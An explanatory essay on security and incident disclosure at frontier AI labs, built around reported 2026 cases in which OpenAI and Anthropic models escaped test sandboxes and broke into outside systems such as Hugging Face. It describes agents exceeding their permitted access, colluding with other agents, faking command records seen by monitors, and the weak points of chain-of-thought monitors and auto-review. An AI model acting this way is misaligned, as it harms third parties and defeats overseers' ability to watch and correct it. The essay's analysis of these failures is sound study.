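# Security practice at frontier AI labs: when safeguards are added and how incidents are disclosed

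## What an AI lab has to protect, and what counts as an incident

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to keep thieves and spies out of their computers. They also have to keep their own models from breaking into computers that belong to someone else, a problem most firms have never had. Critics accuse the labs of adding safeguards late and of admitting failures only after outsiders find them. The labs answer that they protect their systems in layers, that testers have to switch some of those layers off, and that they publish more than the law requires. Checking either side's claims requires knowing when in a model's development a safeguard could have been added, and what the lab knew on which day.

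### What there is to steal, and who might steal it

An AI lab's most valuable possession is a file of numbers called the model weights. An AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts these strengths to improve the model's performance, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's filters or monitoring.

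*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, likened weights to crown jewels. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both models are old now, but the figures show why weights are worth stealing, since a thief avoids the cost of training and can run the model cheaply. Weights fill terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing a copy being transferred out.

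Training methods are much less bulky than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an important technique could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights are already a working model, whereas a stolen method is worth little without chips, data and engineers. But a thief who has those can use the method to improve every later model.

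Labs also have to protect customers' conversations, uploaded files and account details. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the UK National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart, also lists logs, prompts and a developer's assessments of unsafe capabilities as assets. The assessments are easy to overlook, but their descriptions of how a model fails are useful to an attacker.

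A lab also has to protect access to its unreleased models. An intruder with a working login to one of them can use it without copying terabytes of data. If the lab has not yet added deployment safeguards to that model (filters on requests and answers, account checks, monitoring), the login may be worth more than an account on the public product.

RAND sorts attackers by what they can spend on one operation:

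| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | days | up to $1,000 |
| Lone professional | 1 | weeks | up to $10,000 |
| Criminal group | 10 | months | up to $1 million |
| Leading state service | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders on the same level as the criminal groups. A disgruntled researcher has little money but already has authorized access. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed on much, especially what the best-funded states can do, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Many attack methods are mundane. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a training method, and their experts thought even amateurs could manage several of them, such as using exposed passwords or badly configured servers.

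The remaining threat is the lab's own models. In a mild case, an internal coding assistant with broad access shows an employee material they aren't cleared to see. In a severe case, an agent (a model that acts in computer systems with little supervision) attacks someone else's system while carrying out a task, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

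### Three kinds of incident

In an *intrusion*, someone gets into the lab or one of its suppliers. In an *exposure*, the lab leaves something open by mistake, such as a public folder of internal files or a bug that shows one customer's data to another. In a *model break-in*, the lab's model gets into someone else's systems.

The kinds of incident differ in who can see what happened. Intruders hide, so they are partly responsible when a lab is slow to discover an intrusion. An exposure may involve no adversary, and it can be hard to determine whether anyone saw the exposed material before the lab closed the gap. In a model break-in, the lab usually holds the best evidence because it has records of what its model did, while the victim may have no contract with the lab and not know whom to contact. Delay is therefore harder to excuse in a model break-in than in an intrusion.

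Real events can fit more than one of these categories. A break-in by a lab's model is also an intrusion for the victim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* records that the company first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The classification affects what a lab does next. A security team that sees a platform flaw will patch it, while a team that sees misbehaviour has a reason to search old test records for similar cases. Several US state laws also define their own reportable category, the critical safety incident.

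### Where a safeguard can go

Developers can remove dangerous material when they choose a model's training data, the first step in its development. In the second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) find this approach promising. It seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to build weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Hacking is difficult to filter out because attackers want much the same coding skill that customers pay for. Developers also need to protect the data from tampering, since as few as 250 malicious documents planted in it can give an attacker a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

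Training comes next. After the model has learned from the bulk of the data, developers train it further on human ratings of its answers, teach it to refuse harmful requests, and attack it themselves so that it learns to resist. These measures help, but not enough to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that, by the developers' own figures, attackers who use prompt injection (inputs crafted to get around a model's safeguards) still succeed about half the time if they have ten tries. The weights also first exist during training, so controls on who can copy them have to start then.

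Staff often use a model for coding and research well before its release. A lab can limit who uses it and which files and networks it can reach, and can monitor what it does. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Testing overlaps with internal use. The main safeguard during testing is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems and the internet. At release the lab adds account checks, limits on access, and classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block or flag dangerous ones. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is on sale.

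Adding layers of safeguards helps most when they fail independently. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail for the same reason, one in ten still gets through. A layer doesn't count in this calculation if the lab has switched it off or has so far built it only for the public product.

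### Why testers switch safeguards off

A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that it ran such tests in a sandbox with certain safeguards disabled, so that the results would show the models' true capabilities. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes the company's earlier wording, "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

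A lab needs to know a model's underlying skill to decide how much protection the model requires. A model that refuses every hacking task scores zero whatever its skill. That score would mislead the lab, because users can sometimes talk a model out of its refusals, and a thief with the weights can retrain it to remove them. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' written policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities when they test it.

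But the argument for turning safeguards off during testing only covers those that change the model's answers. An alarm on the sandbox's network connection doesn't, so leaving it on barely affects the measurement. When a lab explains that it had safeguards off for testing, it is therefore useful to ask which ones. This matters because in a cyber evaluation the lab asks a model to attack things when it is least inclined to refuse, and relies heavily on the sandbox to contain it.

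### Five dates and two delays

Every incident has five dates. The right-hand column gives an invented example in which a model under test gets out of its sandbox and reads a small software company's customer database.

| Date | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The break-in or exposure begins | 3 March |
| First signal | Evidence reaches someone who could act on it | 5 March: an alert shows odd network traffic, and an engineer dismisses it |
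| Recognition | The lab understands that it has an incident | 24 March: a colleague rereads the logs |
| Notice | The lab tells those affected | 31 March |
| Publication | The public learns of it | 14 April |

The detection delay is the time from the event to its recognition, here 21 days. The notification delay is the time from recognition to notice, here 7 days. The software company learned of the event after 28 days, and the public learned of it after 42.

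The first signal splits the detection delay into two parts. For the first 2 days, the lab had no sign of the incident. For the other 19, it had an alert that someone had misread, so better sensors would not have helped. A lab can also make its response look faster than it was without saying anything false. "We notified the company within a week" is true in this example, but it omits the three-week detection delay. That delay can be much longer when a lab finds an incident through a retrospective review, which is a search of old records for things nobody noticed at the time.

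Sometimes the victim notices an incident first, and their message may be how the lab learns of it. Any notice the lab then sends tells the victim little that is new. Other incidents go unnoticed. RAND observes that most intrusions by the most capable attackers last for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it consulted added that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of never became public. Any list of known incidents therefore includes only those that somebody caught, and a lab with a short list may be secure or may just not be looking.

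### Secure by design, and what "added late" would mean

Complaints about security being added as an afterthought are older than the AI industry. Multics was an early computer system that many people could use at once. Saltzer recounts in *Protection in Multics* that controlled sharing of information was a goal in its first specifications and influenced every stage of the design, starting with changes to the hardware. The specifications of many commercial systems of the time did not treat protection as thoroughly.

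One of the general design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is that a system should deny access unless someone has granted it. Another is that it should check every access, including during start-up and maintenance, when people are tempted to skip the checks. A third is that each program should have only the privileges its job requires. Under these rules, a sandbox starts with no network connections and gains only those that a test needs. The paper's glossary calls this task "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release the data.

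"Secure by design" became government policy in April 2023, when CISA, the US cyber agency, and partners in several countries issued *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). It asks software makers to build protection in from the start instead of adding it to a finished product. That November, the British and American cyber agencies issued guidelines that applied the idea to AI. They warned that security "can often be a secondary consideration" when development moves fast. They called for access controls on models and data in research as well as in deployment, and for plans that assume incidents will happen. The guidelines are not legally binding, and their main audience is companies that build on hosted models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to them, so these labs knew about the standard.

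The principle fits some parts of an AI lab better than others. Engineers can design a login system or a sandbox from a specification, but nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Careful data selection and training are only a loose equivalent.

A safeguard is best counted as "added late" if the hazard was present before the safeguard was operating, so one that starts on release day can be on time or late. A classifier that screens public requests is on time if it starts that day, because there were no public requests before. A network alarm for agents is late if it starts that day and agents have already been running inside the lab for months. For theft of the weights, the hazard begins with the first saved copy. For a model break-in, it begins with the first run in which the model has tools and some possible path to a network.

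A safeguard added after an incident is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, since even a careful designer will miss some routes to an incident. Two other facts help in judging the lab. If it already had the same safeguard on its public product, it chose not to use it internally. If installing the safeguard meant stopping work or rebuilding systems, the lab went through the costly redesign that NCSC warned about.

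A lab can also fail this test while following its own policy. Under the OpenAI policy that METR excerpts, a model with "High" capabilities needs security controls during development, but its safeguards against severe harm only have to be ready before deployment. The policy requires those safeguards during development only at the higher "Critical" level.

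## The case that safeguards come late and disclosure is forced

Critics object to policies that leave safeguards until deployment, and many of them think the labs are just as slow to admit what goes wrong. Security professionals, former lab staff, rival companies and campaigners have each made part of this case, most of them after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At its strongest, the combined argument has five steps:

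1. AI labs compete to release the best model first, and a lab that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals.
2. So labs build their protections around the released product.
3. So models still in training or testing run with weaker protection, although they are often the most capable ones a lab has.
4. Keeping quiet about a failure usually costs a lab little, while disclosing it risks lawsuits, new rules and a damaged reputation.
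5. So the public learns of failures mainly when an outsider speaks first.

Most critics argue for only one or two of these steps, and they disagree about the remedy.

### Racing to release

Complaints about competition predate the break-ins. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Leike was well placed to judge OpenAI's priorities, but his statement doesn't show which safeguards the company postponed. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar charge when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies care more about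 beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, makes the standard argument in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competitive pressure leaves companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. A lab that adds a control loses time, while much of the benefit goes to others whose systems its models would otherwise have broken into. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up development, and faster development then rewards loosening them further.

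In November 2026 the same organisation made this argument against Anthropic, the lab with the most careful reputation. In a statement published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's conclusion that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Two documented facts support the charge. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if adequate safety measures weren't in place. Anthropic's filing for the share sale also described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. These facts are good evidence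 that competition shapes what Anthropic promises, but they have little bearing on how it runs its tests or when it reports a break-in.

### Protection that stops at the product

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. They said that labs often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. Chan said that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models that nobody outside the labs has seen yet. He also suspects that the safety tests labs publish before a release don't represent how the labs have used the model. If so, readers of those tests learn about the released product but little about the version that staff were running months earlier.

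Chan and Manning aren't hostile to the labs, and that same month they co-wrote a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. Chan said only that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, and did not name any of them. Anthropic has been more specific. As Gioino notes, it acknowledged that the Claude models that hacked three companies during testing ran without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

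Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the Hugging Face breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", as quoted by AI Central. OpenAI had switched off the safeties on purpose, but the containment failed because the sandbox had a way out. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) explains that the models had limited network access so that they could install software, and that they found an unknown flaw in the program that supplied it. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents access to a caching proxy (a server that keeps copies of downloaded files) was "entirely unnecessary". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to describing models as going rogue. WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) quotes Cools as saying, "It is a human decision to switch off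 specific safeguards."

Anthropic believed its cyber evaluations had no internet access, but an error left a connection open in a handful of 141,006 runs, and the company took until late July to discover break-ins that dated back as far as April. "A lot of people from a cybersecurity perspective will see that as sloppy," Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson. He said security firms also run dangerous tools in sandboxes, and one that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps regulators.

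Martin's comparison is hard to reconcile with the first step of the argument. Security firms also have rivals and deadlines, so if they still keep their sandboxes working, competition alone can't explain why AI labs don't. The difference may be that nobody has yet held an AI lab accountable for a leaky sandbox.

### Who speaks first

Hugging Face announced in mid-July 2026 that it had detected an intrusion, probably by an AI agent, and OpenAI named itself as the source the following week. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that the public was lucky to hear of it, partly because Hugging Face had gone public and OpenAI "likely felt forced to disclose", though this is a guess about motive. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Zvi gives OpenAI "nonzero credit" for disclosing quickly once it realised that its own models were responsible,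 but notes that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities.

Outsiders can also force a lab to disclose details. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. That day, OpenAI promised a technical report in a new statement, and it published one in late August. The order of events is consistent with the pressure having produced the report, but also with OpenAI having planned it all along.

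Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, criticises the labs for failing to detect incidents, rather than for hiding them. He told Gallagher and colleagues that OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked several organisations between them and that neither had initially detected any of it. "It's negligence at this point," he said.

### What the critics want instead

Martin, Guido and Keirstead are asking for ordinary security engineering. So is Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, who says in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests belong on machines "completely air-gapped away from the internet", meaning with no connection to it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that this might involve flying engineers to a data centre to plug in on site. Ji also wants a manual switch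 that cuts off a model's network access. These measures don't require slowing AI down in general or publishing a model's weights, but they would make tests slower and less convenient. A lab competing closely with others therefore has a reason to put them off unless its rivals have to adopt them too.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help after the breach but added that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in promoting openness, but he also has a concrete example. Gallagher and colleagues report that Hugging Face had to investigate the attack with a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) because it couldn't rely on an American one. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor’s Test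 Just Broke Containment* (2026) explains that the commercial models' guardrails blocked the forensic work, even though OpenAI's models had carried out the attack with their guardrails off.

Other critics doubt that labs should be building such models yet. In *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard*, the columnist Parmy Olson argues that OpenAI probably shouldn't build systems with advanced hacking skills if it can't contain them. Olson points out that a sandbox has bugs like any other software, and that the model inside it is skilled at exploiting them. Pilling's air gap answers part of this, because a model can't use a connection that doesn't exist, but it doesn't help with a coding assistant that a lab's staff use every day on networked machines. Coxon went further than Olson and called for a pause in development.

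These remedies conflict. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone remove its safeguards, which people who think the models are already too dangerous would find hard to accept. AI Central criticises the audits and embedded inspectors that the labs proposed in September 2026. It argues that they would burden open-weight developers, who may have no central organisation to inspect, and would not change how sandboxes are designed. The November statement about Anthropic doesn't settle the dispute. Mint notes that its signatories include both supporters of faster AI progress and people who want to slow down, and one of them is a co-founder of Hugging Face.

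Others think the debate about pace is a distraction. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026) that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has made a similar criticism of Anthropic, whose safety policy she thinks focused too much on future catastrophes from the start. On this view, a lab that calls for a slowdown may be diverting attention from present dangers.

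### Do the steps follow?

All five steps contain factual claims, and three also contain a causal claim, introduced by "so". The causal claims are weaker than the factual ones.

Managers evidently have some choice about safety despite competition, because labs in the same race have moved in different directions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A ranking can't show whether competition is lowering safety at every company, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that it might be. Competition can also give labs a reason to strengthen safeguards, since weak containment can delay a lab that hoped to save time. Gioino reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the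 second time in three months.

The evidence that safeguards cover only the product is much stronger, since Anthropic acknowledged the gap itself. But a shortage of time doesn't explain the gap well, because Anthropic already had the monitoring, and extending a tool to more machines usually takes less work than inventing it. Misplaced trust in the sandbox is a better explanation, and a lab could make that mistake even if it had no competitors. Anthropic thought its tests had no internet access, and OpenAI reduced its guardrails because it thought its models were isolated.

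A lab that cares only about money will keep quiet about a failure when the expected cost of being exposed by an outsider is less than the cost of disclosing it unprompted. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosure costs $10 million and exposure costs $30 million. If the chance of exposure is one in five, silence costs $6 million on average, so the lab keeps quiet. If the chance is one in two, silence costs $15 million on average, so the lab discloses. Once Hugging Face had gone to the authorities, OpenAI's chance of exposure was probably high. An honest company and one that cared only about money would both have disclosed the failure, so OpenAI's prompt announcement is weak evidence about which it is.

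Disclosure may also hurt labs less than the argument assumes, and some of the best evidence comes from other critics. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), which is mainly about the dangers, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that OpenAI turned a major security failure into a publicity opportunity. Olson mentions the cynical reading that frightening stories make a lab's models look powerful to investors. Less than four months after Anthropic admitted its own break-ins, it raised more than $81 billion from its share sale, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. It might have raised more without the break-ins, but admitting them plainly didn't ruin it. Critics can't say both that disclosure is ruinous and that labs profit from it unless they distinguish between types of failure. A story about a model clever enough to escape is flattering to a lab, but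 Anthropic disclosed an unflattering failure, in which somebody forgot to close a connection.

Anthropic's case also weakens the last step of the argument. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to look, but it found the break-ins in its own records, and no outsider broke the news. Nor can anyone work out what share of all failures outsiders reveal. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them."

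### One cause or two

Late safeguards and poor disclosure can have different causes. A lab could hide its failures to avoid lawsuits even if it had no rivals, and a lab racing its competitors could neglect its sandbox yet promptly disclose every break-in. Proving one fault therefore doesn't prove the other, although critics often present them together.

Missing monitoring would produce both late safeguards and forced disclosure. A lab that doesn't watch its unreleased models lacks a safeguard and has nothing to disclose, because it doesn't know what they did. To an outsider, it looks the same as a lab that knew and stayed silent. The Hugging Face case has elements of this. Zvi writes that OpenAI's unreleased model ran for days without human monitoring, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several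 earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Heavier penalties for silence would push a lab to disclose the break-ins it knows about, but they wouldn't help with those it hasn't noticed, and could give it a reason not to look.

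## The case that the labs' safeguards and disclosures are sound

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their record of disclosure and their practice of testing with some safeguards off. They also argue that the protections on their products would have stopped the behaviour seen in their tests. They don't defend the incidents themselves. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach "should never have occurred". In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic commits to fixing its tests as if it alone were responsible, although a contractor, Irregular, had supplied the test environment.

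### Measuring a model before protecting it

Both labs say they switch off classifiers to learn a model's full abilities before choosing its safeguards. If a test underestimates a model, the lab may release it with safeguards meant for a weaker one. OpenAI switches off classifiers for ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software through a given weakness. In some runs, OpenAI also lets the model reason for much longer than its products allow.

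Anthropic's models kept their safety training during the tests that went wrong, although the company uses versions without it for some other tests.

Cyber classifiers also obstructed the outside investigation of the breach, because they can't easily distinguish studying an attack from planning one. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of the breach for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI later gave them access to the model without the classifiers, and they called this access crucial for their work.

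A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning a model writes while it works and alerts staff to anything suspicious. It can stay on during an evaluation without distorting the results, as a network alarm can. OpenAI had such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding use, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. It lists this gap among the causes of the incident and gives no reason why measuring the model would require leaving the monitors off.

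### The hundredfold figure

After the breach, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how prone a model is to compromise other systems while it works on ExploitGym. It then tested the model with the production ChatGPT harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before any request). OpenAI reports that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with this setup. In preliminary experiments with the harness and prompt of Codex, its coding product, the rate was similarly reduced, to under one percent of the rate with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

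OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and its use of "can" leaves unclear whether a hundredfold drop is typical or the best case. It also doesn't name the model it tested. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model, and OpenAI stopped all use of that model on 25 July, so the hundredfold figure may well describe a different model.

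If the hundredfold reduction does carry over, the roughly 700 agents METR counted in the attack on Hugging Face would drop to about seven. Seven might be enough, because a single agent worked out how to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and shared its progress with the rest. But many agents joined partly to help their peers, so the attack might have stalled with only a handful willing to start. The rate per agent isn't enough to tell which outcome is more likely.

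A bigger problem with using the hundredfold figure as a defence is that OpenAI gives no ExploitGym scores alongside it, so readers can't tell whether it supports or undermines the case for testing without safeguards. A prompt that tells a model to stay within bounds doesn't forbid it to hack the assigned target, so the prompt might prevent break-ins without lowering the model's score. In that case, OpenAI could have left the prompt on and still measured the model's skill. If the prompt does lower the score, OpenAI had a reason to leave it off.

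The labs' claims about classifiers are weaker than they sound. OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, so classifiers that blocked the assigned task would have prevented the break-in by preventing the evaluation. Anthropic similarly says that the safeguards on its released models "would have blocked the behaviors identified", but it gives no measurement, and its models had also been assigned to break into a machine. METR thought classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions in the OpenAI case, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

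Auto-review is more relevant because a second model checks actions that need special permission before the first model takes them, and can block them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

OpenAI also calculates that the chain-of-thought monitor it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is an easy test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary.

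### "Safe only if" the sandbox holds

Anthropic writes that testing without the released safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." This is a reasonable defence of the practice for future tests, but it supports the critics' point about the tests that went wrong, because neither lab's sandbox contained its models. By the labs' own standard, those runs were unsafe once a model could reach the internet, whether or not it attacked anyone.

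The condition is also hard to reconcile with the argument from layers. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that no one should rely on a single control, but a test without classifiers or monitoring relies very heavily on its sandbox. The layered defence they describe applies mostly to the product, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't come from the product.

If labs can't fit safeguards to abilities they haven't measured, as they argue, they also can't know how strong a sandbox the first test needs. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it explains that safety testing happens before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. OpenAI says its network controls balanced security and utility according to its understanding of the threat at the time, which means it based the sandbox's strength on an estimate of the abilities it was trying to measure. A lab that took this argument seriously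 would build the first sandbox for the most capable model it thought plausible, then relax it after seeing the results.

OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox through a zero-day, which partly excuses OpenAI because no sandbox can protect against every unknown flaw. Anthropic's models found an open connection. Anthropic counts this difference in its favour because it points to an operational failure more than a misaligned model. Anthropic may be right about the model, but an open connection is a worse fault in a sandbox than a flaw nobody knew about.

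### What an outsider would need to see

OpenAI's technical report calls for several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to beat all of them at once. The company's August results can't show whether it has achieved this, because they cover the harness, classifiers, auto-review and monitor separately and don't reveal whether these controls miss the same attacks.

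Auto-review and chain-of-thought monitoring could both fail for the same reason, because both depend on what a model writes or appears to do. METR found that agents had faked the record of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. The fakes it found were small, obvious trials, and setting them up left visible traces. But OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Models' reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

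To let an outsider check the layered-defence claim, a lab would have to publish at least:

- which layers were on for each kind of training run, test and internal use;
- how many attacks each layer missed, how many got past all of them, and the number of attempts;
- results on attacks that the lab hadn't used to tune the layers;
- how often each layer raises a false alarm, since staff learn to ignore a noisy one;
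- the model's test score with each layer on and off;
- how long staff took to stop a run after an alert.

Some of these figures would help attackers, but a lab could show them to a reviewer in confidence. OpenAI let METR's team read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts over six days on its premises. The team couldn't query the model behind most of the attack, and it didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so its work doesn't confirm the report's claims. In July, Anthropic was discussing broader access with METR, including all transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models.

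### Going public without being made to

The labs have a good case that the law didn't require their main disclosures. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that OpenAI might not have been required to disclose the Hugging Face incident. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In August OpenAI also publicly disclosed two incidents from tests run by outside evaluators.

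Anthropic's disclosure in July is better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's. Two of the three companies its models had broken into hadn't noticed, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third. Anthropic's chance of being found out was probably low, so a company that cared only about money would have had less reason to disclose the break-ins. In October, Anthropic told the US government about another failure, in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

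But a lab can easily exceed a legal minimum that requires almost nothing, and still choose what to leave out. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until after Reuters reported it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI explained that the Hugging Face case had been a security incident, whereas the wiki was a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

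On 16 September, OpenAI proposed a framework for disclosing AI misalignment incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within twelve. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore apply to the cases where delay is least likely to hurt anyone outside the company. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, and it said its first six reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

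### Reasons to take time

One reason to delay disclosure is that attackers can exploit a weakness that is published before its maker has fixed it. When OpenAI (2026) first announced the breach, it withheld details of the flaw in its package software while the vendor worked on a patch. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the companies its models had attacked. Both decisions to withhold details were sensible, but neither is a reason to delay the announcement itself, and OpenAI announced the breach before the patch was ready.

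Anthropic also appeals to the practice of blameless post-mortems, which look for faults in systems and avoid punishing individuals so that staff will admit mistakes. This practice helps a lab learn what went wrong, but it has little bearing on what the company owes its victims. It also needn't make a report vague. Anthropic, for example, listed checks that could have caught its error, including validating every internet connection beforehand and watching the logs in real time.

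On 25 September, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had reviewed and disclosed such incidents more slowly than it wanted. He said it had to balance transparency against the amount of data it had to assess. OpenAI expected the review to take months, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* (2026).

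METR's experience supports Altman's claim that this kind of review is difficult. Many of its roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and the agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, yet it identified all three of its incidents by the day after the review began. It was checking only whether a model in a cyber evaluation had reached the internet, a narrower question than METR's. That suggests a lab can search first for harm to outsiders and tell them about it, while taking as long as it needs to finish the rest of the review.

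### The price of speaking first

Voluntary disclosure draws scrutiny to labs that report their failures and not to labs that stay quiet about similar ones, a flaw the labs didn't create. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress had introduced two bills on frontier AI, one of which explicitly cited the breach, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, Axios reported. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) demanded a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment.

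Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding problems because reporting them automatically brought punishment or a shutdown. Similarly, METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

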